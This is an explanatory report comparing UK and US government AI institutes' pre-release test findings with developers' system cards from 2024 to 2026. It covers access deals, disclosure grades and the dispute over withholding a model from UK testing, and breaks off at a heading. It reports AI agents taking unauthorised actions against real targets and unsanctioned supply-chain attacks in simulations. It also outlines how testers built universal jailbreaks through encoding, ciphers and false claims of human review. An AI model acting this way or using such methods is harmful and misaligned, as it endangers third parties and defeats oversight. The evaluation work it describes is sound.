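# Government institutes' test results and developers' system cards: what each published about the same AI models

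## The institutes, the system cards and how to compare them

Before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test it for dangerous abilities and publish the results in a system card, which some developers call a "model card". The UK and US governments each now run an institute that tests many of the same models. Developers often give these institutes access to a model before its public release. This is usually called pre-deployment testing.

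A model's developer wants to sell it and decides whether to release it. A government institute that tests the model has no product to sell, but it depends on the developer for access. For some models, both have published findings. For others, the public knows what the institute found only because the developer mentioned it in the system card.

### The institutes and their names

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025; the abbreviation UK AISI covers both. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI posted in October 2024, gives its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. At that time, its staff tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they affected people and society (for example,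 by manipulating beliefs), whether they could carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight, and how strong their safeguards were. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that guard against misuse. The posts listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* run from progress reports in early 2024 to evaluations, in 2026, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

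The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In April 2024 the institute agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly and share research and access. The Trump administration replaced it in June 2025 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," in a statement carried by the engineering society ASME in *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

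By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre's published reports on particular models carry the older names.

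The two institutes' remits overlap only partly. According to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI also studies how models behave of their own accord, for instance whether they would sabotage safety research. The American remit mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

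The American centre also has less money than its British counterpart. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the AP anonymously that its staff now reported informally to a White House office. The model assessments that NIST and UK AISI list for the centre in 2026 cover Chinese systems: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with UK AISI, Kimi K3. Anyone can download these open-weight models, so the testers did not need a developer's permission.

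### Access rests on agreement

Institutes need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

That goodwill turned out to depend on the US government. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure. UK AISI said in a letter published that month that, according to Anthropic, only organisations inside the US could use the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the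 latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how secure this access was, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to the Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The British government has since sought statutory powers. In October it proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever in the world they are, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation.

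Testing in the United States has also been voluntary, under both Biden and Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed later, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Commerce Department announced the newer agreements in May 2026, but the details later disappeared from its website, according to iTnews's *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*.

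On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order asking agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking ability. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That part of the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. OpenAI went further, calling for compulsory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI. The administration finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents.

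Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models fall under the framework. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check for errors. Because the results are classified, the public also can't compare them with a developer's system card.

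### What a system card is for

A developer writes a system card to report its test results for a model and to justify the decisions that followed. A typical card covers the model's hacking ability, its knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons, its behavior as an agent (carrying out a series of actions with software tools), and the safeguards around it. Many cards also discuss outside testers, including the institutes.

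The decision usually depends on a capability threshold. The large developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that defines certain levels of dangerous capability in advance and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could create unprecedented ones.

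Definitions like these concern real-world consequences, which no single test measures. The developer has to infer from test scores whether a model meets them, and the answer can remain uncertain. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

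The developer itself sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and makes the decision, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

### What an institute publishes

An institute's report is narrower. It consists mostly of measurements that compare the model with other models or human experts. In 2024, UK AISI's staff described four main ways of making these measurements. They ask a model questions and have a second model grade the answers. They have the model act as an agent on practical tasks, many of them capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. They have specialists probe the model by hand. They also sometimes run studies in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it with ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies are the most direct way to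 learn whether the model makes a difference, but they are too slow to run for every danger.

In a typical finding, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the public summary of a joint British and American test in 2024, reports that the model solved 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, against 29% for the best model UK AISI compared it with. The two institutes called their findings preliminary and added that the safeguard results could not on their own determine the model's risks.

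The institutes did not say whether Anthropic should release the model. The AI Security Institute had explained why a month earlier: the science was too new for independent tests to certify with confidence that a system is safe. It offered an independent check on companies' claims and feedback that developers could use to improve their safeguards. A developer that writes "tested by the UK government" in a system card is therefore reporting that a test took place, not that the government approved the model.

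### Five outcomes

Suppose a developer states in its system card that a new model cannot take over a simulated company network without human help. An institute with access to the same model could leave the public in any of five positions.

| Outcome | What the institute published | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It confirms the developer | Results of its own that support the same conclusion | The institute's staff try the model on a network they built themselves, and it fails there as well. |
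| It adds something new | A result on a matter that the developer left out of the card | The staff find that the model, left to itself, attacks computers outside the exercise. |
| It repeats the developer | The developer's figures or description, with no fresh test | The institute quotes the developer's failure rate as background in a post about something else. |
| It contradicts the developer | Results of its own that support the opposite conclusion | Under comparable conditions the same model takes over the network unaided. |
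| No comparison is possible | Nothing | The developer mentions government testing in the card, and the institute never releases a result. |

These labels belong to single findings. An institute can confirm a developer on hacking and contradict it on safeguards within the same report.

When an institute and a developer publish the same conclusion, readers can easily mistake repetition for confirmation. The second publication confirms the first only if each organisation ran its own test. The AI Security Institute asks developers for their internal results to help calibrate its own work, and those results may then appear in a government document. Confirmation also varies in strength. An institute that reruns a public benchmark checks little more than whether the developer's score was correct. Agreement is much stronger evidence if the institute used its own private tasks, which the developer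 could not have prepared for.

The fifth case is common. It includes every finding that a developer attributes to an institute but that the institute has not reported. Such a finding may well be accurate, but the public has only the developer's word for it, and the developer chose which part to publish.

Institutes leave results unpublished for several reasons. Testers of biological or hacking ability handle information about specific ways to do harm, and some of it is too sensitive to publish. In the 2024 joint report, UK AISI withheld all its biology results, so only the American ones appeared. The American centre has since stopped publishing, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. Readers therefore can't take a missing report as a sign that the testers agreed with the developer or that they found something alarming.

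### When a comparison is fair

Two published results can confirm or contradict each other only if they concern the same version of the model, the same ability or behaviour, and the same kind of claim. Results that differ in any of these can still appear to agree or conflict.

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at many points in training. The checkpoint an institute tests may be older than the one customers use, even if both have the same product name. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but conceded that nobody had worked out how similar the two models need to be. It also asks for a reduced-refusal checkpoint, which declines fewer requests, alongside the version meant for release. A score from the reduced-refusal checkpoint shows what the model can do. Whether a customer could get it to do so depends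 on the safeguards, which can change between the test and the release or afterwards.

The second condition rules out comparing results only because they share a label. "Cyber" covers many skills, and the AI Security Institute found that a single model's performance can vary greatly among them, so a poor result in one is not enough to judge how much the model would help with another. Ability also has to be kept separate from conduct. UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, which concerns what the model can do when asked. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. This second finding concerns conduct, so it would not contradict a developer's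 claim about how well Astra can hack.

The third condition causes the most trouble, because developers and institutes tend to make different kinds of claim. Moving from a measurement, such as a solve rate, to a judgement about risk, such as "this model has not reached the threshold", takes what the AI Security Institute calls risk modelling. Someone has to say who might misuse the model and by what steps, choose tasks that represent those steps, check that they do so realistically, and decide what score would show that the model removes an obstacle that now holds such people back. The institute wrote that evaluation results do not translate into assessments of risk without this work.

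A developer can therefore accept every number in an institute's report and still conclude that its model is below the threshold. The numbers would contradict that conclusion only if the developer had said beforehand which score would put the model above the threshold. In 2024, UK AISI set out to do this for the thresholds it was drawing up, by choosing a set of tests for each threshold and fixing in advance the result that would count as crossing it.

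## How a government finding reaches the public

Usually, the developer and a government institute sign an agreement, the developer grants access to an unreleased model, and the institute tests it and privately tells the developer what it found. The developer may then describe the testing in its system card, and the institute sometimes publishes its own report later. Each controls its own document and can leave the test out.

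### Agreement, testing and feedback

The public knows little about the terms of the agreements. In May 2026 a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). The British government signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum also deals with investment in Britain, and it raised the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. Bathgate pointed out in *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* that this memorandum is not legally binding.

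For a reader of the results, the most important term of a testing agreement would be whether the developer may check or delay what the institute publishes. The two institutes' public summaries of the 2024 joint tests don't address this, and neither does Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's account of a year's work with both governments. If an institute describes a weakness mildly, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence showed only a mild weakness or somebody negotiated the wording.

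The institute chooses its tests, but the developer decides when they can start. Both joint tests in 2024 took place during a "limited period of pre-deployment access", and the institutes acknowledged that more time and resources could have changed their conclusions. For OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, US AISI had specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency help with the hacking tests. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Anthropic cites such expertise, for instance in intelligence analysis, as a reason for working with governments.

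In both 2024 tests, the developer received the findings before releasing the model. By 2025 the exchange was closer. Anthropic described daily contact with the government testers during critical phases, and the testers kept looking for flaws after release. They found several ways past Anthropic's safeguards, which the company then strengthened. They also questioned its wider methods, such as how it monitors a model already in use and what evidence it needs about possible attackers. The public learns about this feedback only if one of the parties describes it.

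### What developers let the testers see

The developer also decides which version of the model to hand over, and this limits what the testers can conclude.

Testing a near-final checkpoint shows how one version of a model behaves shortly before release. The copy of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple mechanisms to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions. Such a score is best read as the minimum the model could do. UK AISI faced a similar limit with Claude Opus 4.5. According to its list of posts, it used a pre-release snapshot of that model in tests, published in November 2025, of whether Claude models act against their developers' intentions.

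A reduced-refusal checkpoint, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only", lets testers measure knowledge that refusals would hide. If an ordinary model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. The helpful-only version will usually attempt an answer. Anthropic reported that these versions also helped government testers score harmful outputs precisely.

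Developers can also switch off the filters around a model. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, try to detect and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic gave the institutes a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. If an attack works only when the filters are off, safety depends on those filters staying in place and working. Testing only the unprotected model reveals little about what an ordinary customer could do. For example, in UK AISI's test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real targets. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off the provider's hacking safeguards, and it cautioned that this setup did not reflect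 commercial use, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Internal documents change what testers can find in the time they have. Anthropic gave testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules, including specific requests that the model should refuse. It also let them see the classifiers' scores. Testers who see the scores can tell whether rewording a blocked attempt brought it closer to success, while an attacker normally learns only that the attempt failed.

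A flaw that testers find with this help is real, though an outsider might never discover it. If testers with this help fail to break the safeguards, that is more reassuring than the same failure by testers without it. Readers can't judge a report that the institute found a jailbreak, or found none, without knowing how much help the testers had.

### What a reader could know on release day

The developer chooses which government findings to include in the system card and how to word them, and the institute does the same in its own report. UK AISI withheld its biology results on o1, as it had for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both times, the institutes wrote only that UK AISI was not publishing them "at this time".

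Even when an institute does publish, the model is usually on the market first. The table gives the dates for four models.

| Model | Released | Institute published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI) | 28 days |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI) | 13 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026, by the 20th (UK AISI) | Under three weeks |
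| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 (UK AISI) | 25 days |

UK AISI's list gives no date for the Mythos Preview post but places it below one from 20 April. The four publications also differ in scope. The 2024 reports covered several kinds of ability, while the Mythos Preview post covered hacking. The Astra post covered only unsanctioned attacks in simulations, so its date is not when UK AISI published everything it learned about that model.

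When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, it already had the institutes' findings, but customers had only what it had chosen to pass on. Four weeks later, customers could read how the model compared with its rivals on the institutes' own tasks, and that British testers had routinely got past its safeguards. This information would have been useful to someone deciding on release day whether to build a product on the model.

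About a week after GPT-6 Astra's release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson stated that UK AISI had tested the model before the public could use it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The statement confirmed OpenAI's claim that a test had happened, but it contained no findings, and the institute published none for almost three more weeks. The spokesperson mentioned Astra because journalists were asking about another model, which UK AISI had not been allowed to test.

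### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released one underlying model under two names on 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 is generally available. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic limited to approved organisations in the United States, lets vetted users do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that Fable 5.1 blocks.

The US government had already intervened over the previous versions. On 12 June it issued a directive barring non-US nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the next day Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. It lifted the directive less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

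A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The US government was also starting to influence who could use new models. In June it asked OpenAI to initially restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. No American administration had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July CNBC reported that the government now decided which organisations got early access to both companies' models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

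About a week after the launch of Mythos 5.1, Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia reported in the Financial Times that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test it beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received access. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which had not verified the story independently, they described it as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. According to a Russian-language version of the story, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a British government source told the newspaper that national security officials feared the start of a trend. The same version reports that some officials suspected the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but that the newspaper had no confirmation.

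Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. A Cabinet Office spokesperson avoided criticising the company, telling ITPro that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that his staff still had early access to some of the most capable models and could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is a more modest aim than testing every important release.

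Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, as Mint also reported. That does not explain why the restriction applied to UK AISI, which had tested Mythos 5 even though that model, as Ticong noted, had also gone only to selected American organisations. The restriction also affected the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks but had no access to Mythos 5.1.

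Politico gave a partial explanation on 24 September. It reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

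The official's account is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested before release that same month, unless American testers had finished with it first. It fits what happened to Mythos 5.1. By October some outlets were reporting the connection as fact. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the American request had led Anthropic to withhold the model. That is the most likely explanation, but it rests on timing and unnamed officials, and Anthropic had given no public explanation when the story was first reported.

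The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position, and Britain's AI minister announced the renewed access the next day. The newspaper credited his lobbying, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk, according to NDTV Profit. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer questions from Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The minister referred to "the latest generation of models" without naming Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's list of posts up to 26 October contains no evaluation of that model, although the institute may have tested it without publishing.

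The missed test mattered even if access came later, because before launch a developer can still change a model's safeguards in response to what testers find. UK AISI was also well placed to check one of Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5.1, having reported the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 weeks earlier. After that report, Anthropic ran simulations in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI could not examine the new model before release to see whether it had improved that much.

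Outside observers drew different lessons. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent", partly because he considers UK AISI more capable overall than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal supports McBride's reasoning, because UK AISI both lost and regained access to the models through decisions made in Washington.

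### Public reports on open-weight models

Governments can test open-weight models without this bargaining, and can publish what they find without risking access to the next model. The US centre has done so, most recently in its 2026 assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US centre and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

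That comparison means the centre has published findings about American models since 2025, but it used them there as a baseline for a Chinese competitor. The 2024 joint reports each focused on an American developer's new model and showed where it did well or badly. In 2025 the centre tested the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic published its own account of the flaws about four months after Opus 4 went on sale, and UK AISI posted a piece on its work with Anthropic and OpenAI a day later.

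American policy has since widened the gap. The government's 2026 process for reviewing models before release applies only to closed models, and in August it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A month later, organisations from the political left and right signed a joint letter asking for the details, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

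The difference has practical reasons. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so warning the developer in private is less useful. A report on a closed model may also involve trade secrets that the developer shared in confidence. And findings that Chinese models lag behind are convenient for a government that wants American companies to lead.

Dependence on access can't be the whole explanation, however. UK AISI relies on the same American companies, and it has published evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, including the unflattering one about Astra's unsanctioned attacks. In July 2026 it compared open and closed models and found that recent open ones performed about as well at hacking as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Publishing these results did not end its access to the companies' models, at least until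 September 2026.

### Private feedback or publication

The best argument for keeping findings private is that publishing an attack before the developer has improved its safeguards gives attackers a working tool. Anthropic says government testers built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests, by encoding harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic then redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers had also recently used an automated system to produce another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defences when it wrote its account. Developers would presumably also hand over fewer internal documents if they expected a government report to reveal the contents.

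This is a reason to delay publication more than to keep findings secret permanently. Security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far such practices could work for AI safeguards. Anthropic's own account shows that a description can be useful without giving instructions for an attack. It named the kinds of attack, including ciphers and false claims that a human had already reviewed the material, without printing the prompts.

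The security argument is much weaker for test scores. Knowing that o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking exercises doesn't help anyone attack a hospital. Publishing such scores lets other scientists criticise the methods, as both institutes invited them to do in 2024, and lets customers and legislators compare the results with the system card. Otherwise legislators have to ask for them, which can be slow. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee complained to UK AISI's director that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute finally offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

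Private feedback may also never reach a rival whose filters have the same weakness. The company that receives it can fix the flaw, leave it alone or describe it favourably in the next system card, and outsiders have little way of knowing which it did unless the institute publishes its own report.

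## What developers' system cards say about government testing

Until an institute publishes its own report, the public can usually learn about its tests only from the developer's system card. In some cards, the developer devotes several paragraphs to a government test, including scores, error margins and the testers' opinion of what the scores mean. In others, the developer gives a single sentence or doesn't mention government testing.

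A five-step scale makes the passages easier to compare.

| Grade | What the developer disclosed | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No government institute | Nothing. An institute may still have tested the model. |
| 1 | That an institute tested the model, without results | Ask for the results |
| 2 | A finding in words | See whether it points the same way as the developer's conclusion |
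| 3 | Numbers | Compare the model with others, and later with the institute's own report |
| 4 | Numbers, with the institute's own judgement and the limits of its access | Judge how far the numbers support the developer's conclusion |

The scale measures disclosure only, not how safe the model is.

### The briefest passage and the fullest

Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, four months before the upgraded version that the British and American institutes tested together. Anthropic wrote in the short model card that UK AISI had tested "a near-final model" and shared the results with US AISI, but the card did not include those results.

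*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this sentence and concludes that UK AISI probably had only "maximally shallow access". The writer argues that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper, and notes that it described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had said that its outside testers could turn safety filters down or off.

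The inference is weak, because companies leave things out of documents for many reasons, but a reader in June 2024 had no better evidence. If UK AISI found nothing worrying, that could have meant the model was harmless or the testers never got past its refusals.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, has four passages on government tests. Two cover CAISI's work on biology and hacking, and two cover UK AISI's work on hacking and safeguards. For the capability tests, OpenAI gave both institutes a "representative launch checkpoint" and a second checkpoint that refused fewer requests.

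The two passages on CAISI's testing are short and contain no scores. On biology, OpenAI reported that CAISI had seen no "broad increase" in capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that lacked refusal training. On hacking, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on two sets of tests, and that specialists who probed it by hand saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. The specialists used the reduced-refusal version only when the launch version refused.

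OpenAI described UK AISI's hacking tests in much more detail. It gave success rates with error margins, GPT-5.4's scores on the same tasks, and an estimate of how long a human expert would need for the hardest exercise. It also reported what sort of network UK AISI thought the model might be able to attack, with the institute's caveats that the simulated networks lacked many defences that real ones have and that scores were still rising when the tests reached their computing limit. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak and that a configuration problem had kept the institute from checking the final safeguards.

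This passage is the most informative in the survey below, but OpenAI didn't state when either institute had access or for how long. It did give dates for SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the same model's knowledge of biology from 2 to 9 April.

OpenAI also did not explain how the government findings related to its own decision that GPT-5.5 fell short of the Critical threshold for hacking, and the two are discussed several pages apart. It justified the decision with its own tests, chiefly of whether the model could break into well-defended and widely used software. UK AISI's opinion concerned weakly defended networks, so it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's decision.

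### Ten cards from 2024 to 2026

The grades for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are based on OpenAI's own text. The grade for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on the sentence quoted in the forum post. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share a system card, the evidence is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Simula, a Norwegian research organisation.

Most of the other grades rely on the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology and regularly grades AI companies on safety. One of its indicators covers whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before release. For that indicator, the Future of Life Institute (2025) combined what developers had published with their survey answers, so an entry can show that a government institute tested a model without showing how much the developer reported in the system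 card. Grades marked "at least" could be higher, either for this reason or because the evidence is someone else's summary.

| Card | Institute named | Subject | Access stated | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | UK AISI | Not stated | Near-final model | 1 |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | None | – | – | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | None | – | – | 0 |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | None | – | – | 0 |
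| GPT-5 (August 2025) | CAISI and UK AISI | Hacking, biology, chemistry, safeguards | Early checkpoints and launch candidates, for outside testers generally | At least 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Misaligned behaviour, such as self-preservation | Early snapshot | At least 2 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | None | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | CAISI | Hacking, biology | Launch and reduced-refusal checkpoints | 2 |
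| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | UK AISI | Hacking, safeguards | Launch and reduced-refusal checkpoints | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | UK AISI | Hacking | Unclear | At least 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | UK AISI | Sabotage of safety research | Unclear | At least 3 |

The table omits several important system cards, including those for o1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so any trend in it is provisional.

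The number for Opus 4.7 comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarizes the card as saying that the model completed roughly five hours' worth of human work on an exercise that would take a person ten hours or more.

### What a zero means

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out on 5 March, seven weeks before the GPT-5.5 card. It describes outside tests by two private organisations, Irregular for hacking and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage, and names no government institute. OpenAI revised the card at least twice, on 17 March and 24 April, without adding any government results. The GPT-5.5 card includes UK AISI's scores for GPT-5.4 as a comparison, so the institute did test the model, but neither card makes clear whether it did so before GPT-5.4 went on sale.

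Outside groups tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for autonomy, hacking, weapons and risks to society. Google described the groups as civil society and commercial organisations but didn't name any. It paid them for their time and let them use the model with the safety filters off, in one case for three to five weeks. The groups chose their own methods, and Google's staff then rated how harmful the resulting outputs were.

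For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, the Future of Life Institute names one outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a trial in a physical laboratory. The institute refers to the others only as third-party evaluators.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside testers a model without refusal training, for more than five weeks. That is longer than either OpenAI or Google reported. But xAI didn't identify the testers, so nobody can ask them what they found or whether they had the access that xAI described.

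xAI used Inspect, a software toolkit that UK AISI makes, to run its own hacking tests on Grok 4, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anyone can use Inspect, so xAI's use of it doesn't mean that UK AISI tested the model.

Meta mentioned no outside testing of Llama 4 before release.

### Differences over time, between developers and between institutes

Anthropic mentioned government testing without details in June 2024 and included numbers from it in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has more on government testing than any other card in the table, but the company's previous card didn't mention any. Both companies' disclosure has grown unevenly, and neither seems to follow a fixed rule about what to include.

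Whether a system card names a government institute depends more on the developer than on when the card was published. Most of the surveyed cards from OpenAI and Anthropic name at least one institute, while none from Google, Meta or xAI do. This is probably partly because OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024, well before Google DeepMind and xAI. That will not explain omissions from future cards, because Google DeepMind and xAI now have agreements too, and UK AISI has begun testing Gemini 4 Argon.

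All the numbers in the survey come from UK AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card describes CAISI's hacking tests only in words, immediately before a passage full of UK AISI scores on the same subject. CAISI's work on biology, where results are more sensitive than hacking scores, therefore does not fully explain the difference. CAISI may have asked OpenAI to leave its scores out or given the company only a summary, or OpenAI may have made the choice itself. The evidence for a difference between the institutes comes largely from this card, the only one in the table that allows a detailed comparison of the two.

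### Who controls the wording

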